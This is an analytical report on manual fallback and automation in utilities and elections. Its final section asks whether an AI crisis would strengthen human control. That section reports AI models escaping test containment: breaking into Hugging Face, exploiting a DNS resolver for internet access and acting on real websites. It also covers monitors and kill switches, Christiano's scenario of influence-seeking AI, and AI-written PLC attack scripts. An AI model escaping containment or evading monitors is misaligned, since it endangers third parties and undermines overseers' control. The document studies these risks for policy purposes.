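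Neither of those reversals meant abandoning much new equipment. The exchange already had its electronic system, and an engineer can open or close a remote connection in an afternoon. So the money already spent in the first example may matter more than whether the change was toward automation or manual control. A crisis will probably have a lasting effect if it leads a utility to buy something durable, but not if it only changes how people use what they already have. A return to manual operation usually changes only how people use existing equipment, because it mostly requires practice.

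Some refusals to automate have lasted too. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, has kept its water system off outside networks since before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The city gives up the savings from remote access, but the policy requires no annual drill, and a utilities director who supports it only has to keep refusing to connect the system.

The list also includes only cases that somebody thought worth recording. A town that dropped a remote-control project after a strike, or kept its hand switches for 30 years out of habit, would leave few records, so the list cannot be treated as a fair sample.

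### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

The most direct attempt to turn Ukraine's experience into lasting American policy began less than six months after the 2015 attack. On June 6, 2016, Senators Angus King of Maine, Jim Risch of Idaho and two colleagues introduced a bill to study simpler controls for the most important parts of the energy system.

*King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks* (2017), a press release from Senator Angus King's office, describes a bill that would examine replacing vulnerable computer-connected devices with "analog and human-operated systems". An attacker would then have to touch the equipment to affect it. The press release argued that the attack in Ukraine could have been worse if the country had not relied on manual technology.

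A spokesperson for Idaho National Laboratory, which had helped inspire the idea, instead described the technology to Power Magazine as a "disrupter", a physical device that limits what a remote command can do to a machine (*Senators Renew Push for Return to Analog in Grid Cybersecurity Bill*). The device works by itself, much like an electromechanical relay, so it protects equipment from the network without requiring an additional worker.

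Rob Manning of EPRI doubted that even this was practical. He told the magazine that the grid had become far more complex since the days of analog controls, and that inserting analog devices would have unintended consequences and compromise newer functions such as integrating renewable power. Robert Lee of Dragos supported the idea but warned against treating it as a "silver bullet". A simple backup can stop some attacks, but in 2015 the attackers used the grid's ordinary functions against it.

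The bill took three and a half years to become law. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) traces its history. The first version got a hearing in July 2016 and went no further. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2017, and the Senate passed that version by voice vote on December 28, 2018, days before the Congress ended. They introduced it a third time in January 2019, and it became law on December 20, 2019, as section 5726 of the annual defense act.

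By the time the law was enacted, human operators no longer appeared in the description of the program. The enacted text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, set up a two-year pilot program at the national laboratories to evaluate ways to isolate and defend control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems", "purpose-built control systems" and "physical controls". A hand switch might count as a physical control, but the law doesn't mention anyone operating it. The Office of Senator Risch (2019) described the aim at the time as replacing networked systems with "less complex connections".

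The law was also weak. Companies took part voluntarily, and no agency gained the power to issue new regulations. The law authorized $11.5 million, but that didn't guarantee Congress would provide the money. For comparison, an Energy Department official had told the Senate in 2017 that the department had invested more than $210 million in cybersecurity research since 2010. The official's examples were mostly software, including a "self-healing" framework for the grid and a project to measure automated responses to attacks.

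The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) lists the program's work. People from 35 organizations described 20 new categories of weakness in industrial control systems, drew up model designs for energy companies' control networks, and compiled a searchable table of more than 75 security standards. They also wrote a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which means designing physical systems so that a successful intruder can do less damage, but the list does not include any analog devices that utilities installed.

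A utility could still have installed such devices without any public record, because the law exempts information that companies share under the program from disclosure. The closest public evidence comes from a related Idaho program that began in 2016, before the law existed. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, reports that the Idaho program's engineers studied the utility Florida Power and Light as an attacker would, then identified engineering changes that would stop an attack from spreading. They have since carried out more than 35 training and security projects with utilities and military sites. Oberhaus doesn't say how many devices they installed or connect those devices to the law.

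The strategy may have had more lasting influence than the pilot. The senators' idea started from crews closing breakers by hand, but the part that spread was cyber-informed engineering, a way of designing machines. Idaho's environmental agency has considered it in water projects since 2023, and in 2025 began giving grant applications credit for including it. Menser reports that 45 percent of the towns and other applicants that responded to the agency planned to include it. This avoids the problem of annual costs, because a town pays for a safer design once, when it is replacing equipment anyway.

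### CI Fortify

Australia took a different approach in 2025 with guidance called CI Fortify, which focuses on keeping a service running after the operator has cut its networks. CISA launched an American version on May 5, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, CISA asked operators to plan for a crisis in which they can't trust the internet, telephone networks or their suppliers, and in which attackers are already inside the operational technology (OT).

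Under the American version of CI Fortify, operators need two abilities. The first is isolation, which SecurityWeek reports they should be able to maintain for "weeks or even months". The second is recovery, which includes keeping backups and, as the hospital association AHA (2026) summarizes it, practicing a change to manual systems in case isolation fails and components stop working. Manual operation is therefore the last resort, after the operator has tried to save the automation by disconnecting it.

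CISA (2026) announced more detailed guidance with Australia and other partners on July 28, 2026, within days of the attack on Minnesota's water systems. That was too soon for the guidance to be a response to the attack.

The guidance sets out six steps. An operator first identifies the systems its service can't run without. It then identifies its critical customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a target for what they need, in megawatts or gallons a day. Next it groups its equipment by importance and exposure, maps every connection to the vital systems, and builds points where it can cut those connections. Finally, it writes a plan and tests it. The guidance's example plan, for a fictional electricity company, has five stages, starting with shutting out remote workers and ending with complete isolation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to decide in advance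 what would trigger each stage and to keep a paper copy of the plan.

Testing matters because control systems often depend on office computers in ways that operators have forgotten. A control network may get its clock signal from a corporate server, or check passwords against one. If the operator cuts the link, equipment that no hacker has touched may stop working. The guidance recommends periodically isolating all the vital systems together, since testing only a few can miss these dependencies.

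A utility with equipment spread over a wide area may not be able to isolate every site. For these utilities, the guidance recommends dedicated fiber or strong encryption on the links they can't give up. That would apply to a city like Plymouth, whose water towers and lift stations reported over cellular connections. Isolating all those sites would have cut off contact much as the attack did, although the city could have chosen when to do it and the controllers' passwords would have remained intact.

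The guidance warns that isolation will "trigger manual processes" and tells operators to consider how they would work this way for an extended period. A utility can cover a few days with overtime and borrowed staff, but for months it would need people on its own payroll who know the work. Isolation also creates new security problems. The isolated computers miss software updates, and staff have to carry files to them on portable drives, which can introduce malware.

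None of this is binding. The guidance often tells operators what they "must" do, but they face no penalty if they don't, and the law firm Crowell describes CISA's call for manual drills as a recommendation. CISA has also offered to assess the preparations of operators that take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The joint guidance says that separating the networks will take "time and resource investment" but offers no money for it. Operators must pay once for duplicate switches and servers, and every year for staff and tests. A big electricity company might add these costs to its rates, but Braham, with two public works employees, would have trouble completing the map of its connections.

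### Paper ballots

American voting has moved toward automation and then back to paper within 25 years. The return to paper is the strongest case of a lasting retreat from automation. The federal government has classified election systems as critical infrastructure since January 2017.

The first crisis was the disputed presidential election of 2000, which discredited punch-card ballots. Congress passed a law in 2002 to phase out punch cards and lever machines, and many states bought touch-screen machines that stored votes directly in computer memory. Some also printed a record for the voter to check, but many didn't. If the argument about sunk costs were right, states would have kept these machines, because they had already paid for them in response to an emergency.

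Paperless voting machines didn't last. Russian cyberattacks on election infrastructure in 2016 drew attention to a weakness that security experts had pointed out for years. If a person or a fault altered the votes in a paperless machine, officials had no paper record to check them against. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors paper ballots, reports that states then replaced these machines quickly, with help from more than $800 million in federal money.

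The institute estimated that 82 percent of all votes had a paper record in 2016 and 93 percent in 2020, figures that Election Law Blog reproduces. Before the 2024 election, it expected about 98 percent. Almost a quarter of Election Day voters in 2016 were due to use machines without a paper backup. This share is higher than the 18 percent of all votes without a paper record because mail voters use paper wherever they live.

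Some of the 2020 increase in the share of votes with a paper record came from more people voting by mail during the pandemic. Mail voting probably wasn't the main cause, because the share seems to have risen further since then, even though the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025) found that mail voting had declined to about 30 percent of ballots in 2024. The commission also found that more than 98 percent of election jurisdictions used equipment with a paper ballot or a paper record that officials can audit. That figure counts jurisdictions regardless of size, so it supports the forecast about votes only indirectly.

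Machines still do most of the work after the return to paper ballots. Scanners do the first count because they are faster, cheaper and more accurate than people. In some places, voters make their selections on a touch screen, which prints the ballot. The change gave people a record that the computer can't alter after the voter has checked it. Forty-eight states require some kind of audit after an election. In the states most likely to decide the 2024 presidential race, officials count a sample of the paper ballots by hand and compare it with the machine's total.

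Sampling keeps the human work small. Suppose that someone has altered the machine count in 5 percent of a state's several thousand precincts, and officials hand-count 60 precincts that they choose at random. The chance that they include at least one altered precinct is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

So checking 60 precincts gives a 95 percent chance of finding a problem that affects hundreds. In a close race, altering 1 percent of precincts might be enough to change the winner, and the same sample would find one only about 45 percent of the time. Officials then need a larger sample or a full recount, which they can do because every ballot is on paper. (State audits differ in their methods, and this example is simpler than most of them.)

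Several things helped paper last where manual fallback elsewhere has tended to fade. Federal money paid for much of the new equipment, and many of the paperless machines were old and due for replacement anyway. State laws require the audits. The losing side in every close election also has a strong reason to want a recount, whereas water customers seldom ask whether the pumps can be run by hand.

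The biggest difference, though, is probably that voters and officials use the paper at every election, so nobody has to maintain a separate skill for an emergency that may never come. A water utility could imitate this by running one well by hand each week, although it would be paying staff to do something the PLC does well. The comparison is also limited because election officials can take days to audit a finished count, and a check after the fact wouldn't help an operator who has to keep a pump running in the meantime.

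### Water rules before and after July 2026

EPA tried to make cybersecurity reviews of water systems mandatory three years before the July attacks. In March 2023 it issued a memo requiring states to evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology during sanitary surveys, the inspections they carry out at water systems every three years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), opponents asked a court to review the memo, arguing that EPA had not followed the procedure federal law sets for making rules and that the Safe Drinking Water Act didn't let it extend the surveys to cybersecurity. EPA withdrew the memo in October 2023, a month before the attack on Aliquippa.

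The dispute was about EPA's authority, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether the inspections would have worked. Under an older requirement, water systems serving more than 3,300 people must still assess their risks, including those to automated systems, and prepare an emergency plan. The systems certify their own compliance. EPA said in 2024 that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of this requirement. The assessments are voluntary for the about 81 percent of community water systems below the threshold, including the one in Braham, which has 1,700 residents.

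After July 2026, the strongest federal proposal came from Senator Adam Schiff of California. The U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) would give EPA the explicit authority that opponents said it lacked in 2023. EPA would set baseline cybersecurity standards, which could vary by system size, and would enforce them unless a state took over enforcement. The bill would authorize $300 million a year from 2027 through 2032 to help drinking water systems comply. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) lists another $300 million for wastewater.

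The senator's outline doesn't mention manual operation. EPA could still include it in the standards, since the bill defines resilience partly as the ability to withstand an attack without interrupting service. If EPA divided the $300 million evenly among the country's roughly 49,500 community water systems, each would get about $6,000 a year, enough to replace six of Alpena Township's old modems but not to pay for an operator. Some towns would get more, because the bill gives priority to the systems with the greatest need.

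Passing such a bill would be difficult. Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, notes that Republicans and the industry have long fought cybersecurity standards for water. Several water associations prefer an independent body that would write standards under EPA's supervision, as NERC does for electricity under FERC. The Congressional Research Service points out that a failure on the high-voltage grid can spread across several states, while a failure at a water system usually affects one community, so the usual argument for common rules is weaker for water.

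Bills that only provide money have broader support. Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, and Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed doubling certain grants and technical assistance, according to the Office of Congressman Brad Finstad's *Finstad, Deluzio Introduce the Water Authority Cybersecurity Protection Act*. A larger Senate water bill would let a resilience program with $25 million a year fund cybersecurity, but a committee approved it on July 23, before the attacks, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). That bill would also pay for cybersecurity training, which could help a town run its remote controls more safely but might not prepare anyone to work without them.

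All of these were still proposals in late August, and even an enacted program may never receive funding. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had not specified any funding for two existing programs that could help water systems with cybersecurity. Shea (2026) reported in September that Illinois lawmakers were also still working out the details of a bill to strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities.

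The National Rural Water Association and a group of hackers called DEF CON Franklin launched the Water Watch Center in August, and by late November it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). The center pays security companies to watch for intruders and advise the utilities on their defenses. This is a sensible use of limited money, because one company can monitor many small towns that could never afford a security specialist. The monitoring also makes a successful attack less likely, which weakens the financial case for paying staff to practice running the pumps by hand.

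## Whether an AI crisis would strengthen or suspend human control

Cyberattacks have sent several utilities back to working their equipment in person, at least for a while. A serious AI incident might do the same on a larger scale, and leave people with more control over infrastructure than they had before. That hopeful argument needs four premises:

1. The crisis discredits automated control in general, rather than one product or one careless connection.
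2. Operators can tell which system is at fault and disconnect it.
3. People can run the service without it.
4. Rivals who keep their automation do not gain a decisive advantage in the meantime.

If each premise had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). The 80 percent is invented, but it shows that an argument can have four likely steps and an unlikely conclusion. How operators respond also depends on which premise fails. They may shut everything down if they can't find the faulty system, or leave the automation on despite the risk if they can't run the service by hand.

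"AI crisis" can mean at least three things. People might use AI tools to attack infrastructure, an AI system might misbehave while running part of it, or a war or a technological race might make AI look too useful to restrain.

### Attack scripts written by AI

On August 19, 2026, about three weeks after the attacks on American water systems, federal agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for a common family of Siemens PLCs. The National Security Agency's statement on the warning (NSA, 2026) listed energy, water, chemical and food companies among the targets. The agencies did not say who was responsible. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that the agencies thought the hackers were mainly doing reconnaissance to prepare for later disruption.

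The agencies said that AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to write a working script. An attacker might once have had to buy a controller or study its manuals. Experts interviewed for *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) agreed, but said that AI wasn't fundamentally changing how hackers get in. The weaknesses, such as a PLC on the open internet, are the same as before.

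In a test published in October, the security company Frenos gave 10 AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. It made 2,520 attempts to get a complete plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded only 18 to 32 percent of the time. Among the models that anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded 36 percent of the time and the best American one 5 percent.

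These were plans on paper, so the test doesn't show how often they would work against a real plant. Frenos didn't name the models, and its fairly simple setup may have understated what they could do. The company also sells security testing for industrial systems, and its chief executive was one of the experts who commented on the August warning, so the test and the warning are not fully independent evidence.

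Attacks like these give utilities little reason to give up automatic control. The agencies advised utilities to install patches, isolate controllers from the internet, restrict access and monitor their networks for unusual activity. A utility can do all of that while its PLCs keep running the pumps. The premise that a crisis discredits automated control therefore looks weak here, because the problem these attacks expose is the controllers' connection to the internet.

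Operators may also respond by shutting down. The Telegraph reported in August that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown, with no effect on the country's wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown. A large grid can usually cover for one missing plant, so the owner can keep it offline while investigators work, but a town can't do the same with its only water plant.

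### Manual pumps and automatic defenses

One attack can push a utility toward automated defense of its network and manual operation of its equipment at the same time. Suppose a script reaches the PLC at a pumping station at 2 a.m. and starts trying passwords. It may need only seconds to get in, and the one operator on call is asleep, so only software can block the connection in time. If the script gets through and changes the pump's program, the tank still holds several hours of water, so the operator has time to drive out and switch the pump to manual control.

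The software also makes the operator more useful or, in Acemoglu's terms, complements the operator's labor. An automatic alarm can cut the time it takes to notice a problem from hours to seconds, which leaves the operator more time to drive to the site and act.

Deciding how much authority to give the software is harder. Suppose it examines 2,000 connections a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. That makes two false alarms a day, or about 7,300 in ten years. If the utility suffers one real attack in that time, nearly every alarm will be false. Staff would soon disable the software if each alarm cut a station off completely and sent someone out to it, but requiring a person to approve every block would let real attacks through at night.

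A sensible compromise is to let the software block a single connection by itself but have a person decide whether to isolate a whole station. An engineer can fix a wrongly blocked connection with a phone call, but wrongly isolating a station requires a trip and leaves the control room without readings. The AI-written scripts make even this compromise harder to apply because the hackers disguised them as legitimate monitoring tools, so someone at the utility has to know which tools belong there.

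The best figures on the value of monitoring come from Dragos, a company that sells it. Robert Lee of Dragos writes that industrial companies with comprehensive monitoring of their operational technology detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry (Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*). Companies that can afford such monitoring probably have better security in other ways, so monitoring may explain only part of the gap. A five-day response is also far too slow to stop a script that works in seconds.

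### When the AI is already inside

A different crisis would begin with an AI system that a utility had chosen to install. Lee says early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where its output changes what equipment does, and that some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms.

A crisis of this kind is more likely to discredit automated control, since there is no intruder to blame. But its cause is also harder to find. Lee writes that when something goes wrong in a plant, too many organizations can't determine what happened, when or why, because they never recorded the data. At Oldsmar, it took two years for the public to learn that the reported hacker may never have existed. With an AI system in the plant, investigators would have to consider the software's decisions as well as an intruder or an employee's mistake.

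Timing could make the search even harder. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems struggle with cascading failures and crises that go beyond the assumptions built into their training. If so, an AI system is most likely to misbehave when the utility is already dealing with a storm or a blackout, which would give operators many other possible explanations for what they see.

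Operators don't need to know the cause before they disconnect something, however. In 2015, Ukrainian dispatchers shut down their SCADA system once they saw that the commands were coming through it, long before anyone understood the attack. The cause matters more for deciding when to reconnect, and here AI differs from ordinary control software. After an intrusion, a utility can reload a clean copy of a PLC's program, as Braham appears to have done with its backup. If an AI model misbehaved without any tampering, a clean copy would have the same fault. The utility would have to use an earlier version or a different product, or go without AI.

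### How AI companies handled their own incidents

AI companies had to make similar decisions in 2026, when their own systems broke out of tests. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI then paused one kind of training on the newest models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold.

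Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added automatic monitors, which alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they must pause the run. Pausing is therefore the default when staff are unsure. The monitors add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work they cover.

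A similar but smaller incident occurred on September 20, when a research model exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver, a service that looks up internet addresses, and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central halt system called the Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For research on the most advanced models, output also stops if the Control Room fails, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026).

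Anthropic, a rival company, reported in October that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. The company called the impact minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Both companies kept using AI but cut a connection, much as utilities do when they isolate their control systems. OpenAI also gave people more control over whether a run may continue, while automating more of the work around that decision. Its strongest models now attack its containment to look for gaps, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists ways they found to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI therefore relies on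 AI to check whether people can contain AI, which would be a problem if those models held something back.

### Why a laboratory can pause and a utility can't

A laboratory can save a half-trained model and resume training two weeks later. The delay costs money and may put the laboratory behind its competitors, but nobody loses an essential service. OpenAI's pauses applied to training and evaluation, not to the released models its customers were using. A company that withdrew its main product for 11 days would be a fairer comparison with a water utility, but the 2026 pauses give little evidence of whether an AI company would do that.

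A training run can also be stopped safely. The worst result is lost time, so it makes sense for output to stop when the Control Room breaks. The wastewater plant in Trygar's account also stopped when its SCADA system failed, but in that case the stoppage was the accident.

Speed also matters. Thirty-five seconds is quick for a laboratory and quick enough for a well with a full tank, but it is too slow for a grid that depends on inverters, where frequency could fall far enough to cut off customers in about a second. An operator who halted the AI system controlling those inverters to prevent a blackout would cause one unless something simpler took over immediately, such as fixed local settings that engineers had already tested.

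The last difference is money. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for its monitoring, but a town with two public works employees can't absorb a 20 percent increase in any of its costs as easily.

### Dependence that grows before the crisis

People can run the service manually only if the utility has kept the means to do so, and AI could erode those means without any single decision to remove human control. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labor gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with the resulting cyberattacks ever since.

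Suppose a utility replaces eight of its ten operators with an AI system and keeps an off switch. The two remaining operators would satisfy a rule requiring a person to be in charge, but they couldn't do the work of ten, so turning the system off would mean cutting service. Knowing this, managers might leave it running through warnings they would once have acted on.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a more dangerous version in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In his scenario, institutions hand more and more functions to AI systems because the systems work well. Some of those systems have come to seek influence, and they behave well because doing so helps them gain it. Eventually, society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Then a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, causes a few systems to fail. The resulting disruption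 pushes others further from the conditions they were trained on, and those fail too.

In this account, the crisis exposes a dependence that built up earlier, while things were going well. People may want control back more than ever but find they can no longer take it. Leaders might keep their formal authority over an automated institution but discover that it no longer follows their orders.

The claim that AI systems would seek influence is the most disputed part of the argument, but the rest doesn't depend on it. Systems that share a supplier or were trained on similar data could fail together in an unusual emergency without seeking influence, which is close to what Sharma and Pursiainen worry about. The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 spread partly because non-intelligent equipment with similar settings reacted in the same way.

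One could reasonably object that smaller failures will come first and frighten people into keeping a fallback. The AI companies' pauses in 2026, after incidents that did limited harm, give this some support. But those incidents warned laboratories, which could respond cheaply. Utilities received no comparable warning about AI in their own control loops, and the yearly cost of a fallback gives them a reason to drop it. Much depends on whether the first serious failure at a utility comes while enough trained people still work there. For that reason, Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now, before reversing course becomes too expensive.

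Lee raises a less dramatic possibility, in which an AI supplier goes out of business in a market downturn and its product disappears overnight. The utility would have to run without the product even though nobody distrusted the technology. Manual fallback would be useful in that case too, whatever one's view of AI risk.

### When rivals keep their automation

The premise about rivals matters most in a war or a race. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND war game about a crisis in East Asia in which the opposing forces had many autonomous systems. Some players set their systems to act autonomously to show resolve, and the speed of the machines contributed to an escalation that nobody had intended.

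So at least some players gave up human control because of a crisis. But this was only one fictional game about military forces, and the players had an enemy to impress, which a water utility does not. The game is better evidence about what a defense ministry might do than about what a power company might do.

AI companies had a milder version of the same problem. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that it didn't need to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow AI development, and that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. On September 29 AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Binding safety bills stalled in Congress.

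Competition therefore didn't prevent pauses of about two weeks. It is less clear whether a company would stop for six months while its rivals carried on. OpenAI has argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. It wants shared rules for that reason, though a company that has already slowed down would also benefit if its competitors had to slow down.

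Most water and electricity distributors have no direct competitors. When Braham ran its plant from inside the building, its customers could not switch to Plymouth's water. So the premise about rivals is probably the easiest of the four for local utilities to satisfy. It is harder for ports, airlines, telephone companies and stock exchanges because their customers can go elsewhere.

A government in a race could still pressure a utility that has no rivals of its own. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on infrastructure for power, water and communications, while that same infrastructure increasingly uses AI. If a government believed that its data centers would decide a conflict, it would not want the local grid to spend a month on slower manual switching. It might ask the utility to keep its automation running despite doubts that would justify turning it off in peacetime.

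### What the law requires

A law could protect human control from these pressures by requiring operators to preserve it. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) came close to doing this. As introduced, it would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The operator would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review that plan every year. These legal duties are close to the second and third premises.

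Legislators then removed them. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that the governor signed the amended bill on April 16, 2025. The version now in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires only that the operator write a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system and take a recognized framework into account. A plan prepared under federal requirements meets this requirement.

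The act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing, so it is perhaps surprising that it ever contained a shutdown duty. Similar bills elsewhere follow the weaker version. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, as a House committee reported it, calls for a risk management policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterward, but includes no duty to return to human control. A New Hampshire bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

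The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require AI developers, rather than utilities, to be able to stop an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would initially cover developers that earn at least $500 million a year from a system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to stop its system. Ignoring an order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

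The bill would require the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. But it would not require anyone to make sure a backup exists. The developer would have to notify users of a shutdown order only after receiving it, and only as far as practicable, so a utility might learn of the order only when its software stopped responding.

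O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, objects that attackers could exploit a mandatory kill switch. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, and researchers soon found a serious flaw in it. O'Grady fears that as AI agents spread into power grids and water systems, a kill switch would give an attacker a single point from which to disable them.

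The danger is real, since attackers in Ukraine used a legitimate control to cause a blackout. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can already cut off its customers. The bill before Congress would mostly require companies to keep that ability working and let the government order them to use it. O'Grady's argument is also a good reason for utilities to have a fallback, which would reduce the harm from an accidental or malicious shutdown.

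O'Grady also notes that the bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is how the incidents that prompted the bill began. The exemption may be narrower than it sounds, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a test that reaches another company's computers is hardly controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that such a test is still exempt.

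The European Union's AI Act goes furthest on human oversight. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The organization using it must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported.

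| Measure | Must someone be able to stop the AI? | Must the service be able to run without it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana bill, as introduced | Yes, the operator | Yes, under a tested plan | Amended before passage |
| Montana law | No | No | In force since April 2025 |
| Ohio bill, as reported | No | No | Proposal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, the developer | No, but regulators must consider backups | Proposal |
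| EU AI Act | Yes, through the system's design and trained staff | No general duty | Postponed to December 2027 |

Of the five, only Montana's discarded draft would have required an operator to keep the service running after turning the AI off. A stop button under the European law protects people from the AI system, but it doesn't provide the trained crew or hand switch needed to run the service without AI.

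The laws also leave out cybersecurity tools, one of the places where a cyberattack is most likely to add automation. The Montana Legislature's final text exempts cybersecurity technology from its definition of critical AI. Ohio's bill does the same for tools used only for cybersecurity, and the European act doesn't count components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components. A utility could therefore let defensive software cut off a pumping station without triggering these particular duties, even though the effect on the pump might be the same as if the control system had made the decision.

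Regulators can also relax the rules about who may run infrastructure during an emergency. In March 2020, FERC and NERC said they would accept the pandemic as a reason for some grid operators not to obtain or renew their certification that year. They still expected people to run the grid, since no machine could do it for them. If a certified AI system had been available, the regulators could have chosen to let it run the grid instead.

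### Missing workers and untrusted controls

Suppose a pandemic keeps half of a utility's crew at home in the same week that an attack or a misbehaving AI system makes the utility's controls untrustworthy. The staff shortage is a reason to automate more, but the untrustworthy controls are a reason to return to manual operation, so someone has to weigh the two.

A made-up sewage station shows how the weighing might go. Running it by hand through the emergency costs $2,000 in labor. Shutting it down causes an overflow that costs $20,000. If the utility leaves the controls on and they misbehave, the damage comes to $100,000. Let q be the chance that they do. The expected cost of leaving them on is

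q × $100,000

With a full crew, the utility should switch to manual as soon as q exceeds 2 percent, because the expected damage then exceeds the $2,000 in labor. If it has nobody to send, its only alternative is the $20,000 shutdown, so it should leave the controls on until q reaches 20 percent. Between 2 and 20 percent, the same doubts about the same equipment lead to manual operation in a well-staffed utility and continued automation in a short-staffed one. The short-staffed utility accepts up to ten times as much risk, even though its controls are no safer.

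Above 20 percent, it should shut the station down, as Colonial Pipeline did with most of its system when it feared its controls were at risk. That doesn't strengthen human control either, except that a person decides to stop.

A few workers can do better by restoring trust in the local automation than by running the stations by hand. Suppose a technician makes one $500 visit to cut a station's outside connections and reload a clean program, which lowers q from 10 percent to 1 percent. The expected cost is $1,500, less than the $2,000 for manual operation. This approach also takes far less labor. In the earlier example of 20 pumping stations, one person could run only two by hand in an eight-hour shift but could isolate and reload ten, if each needed a single 45-minute visit.

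Braham's recovery fits this approach better than it fits a simple return to manual work. Braham's two employees couldn't have stood at the pump all day, and with a restored backup they may not have needed to.

The method works only if a clean program exists and someone knows how to load it. It would also fail if the fault lay in the AI model. The utility would then need simpler controls that could run the station without the AI, such as a float switch or an ordinary PLC program. If it had removed those when it installed the AI, it would have to choose between running a system it distrusts and providing no service.

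A utility in that position might be most tempted by an offer from another AI supplier, whose software would be unaffected by the illness and could start work sooner than a new employee could qualify. A government facing overflowing sewers might waive a rule that requires a person to approve each command, intending to restore it once the crew recovered. By then the utility would have a working system, a smaller wage bill and staff who had spent the emergency monitoring screens, all of which could make the rule harder to restore.
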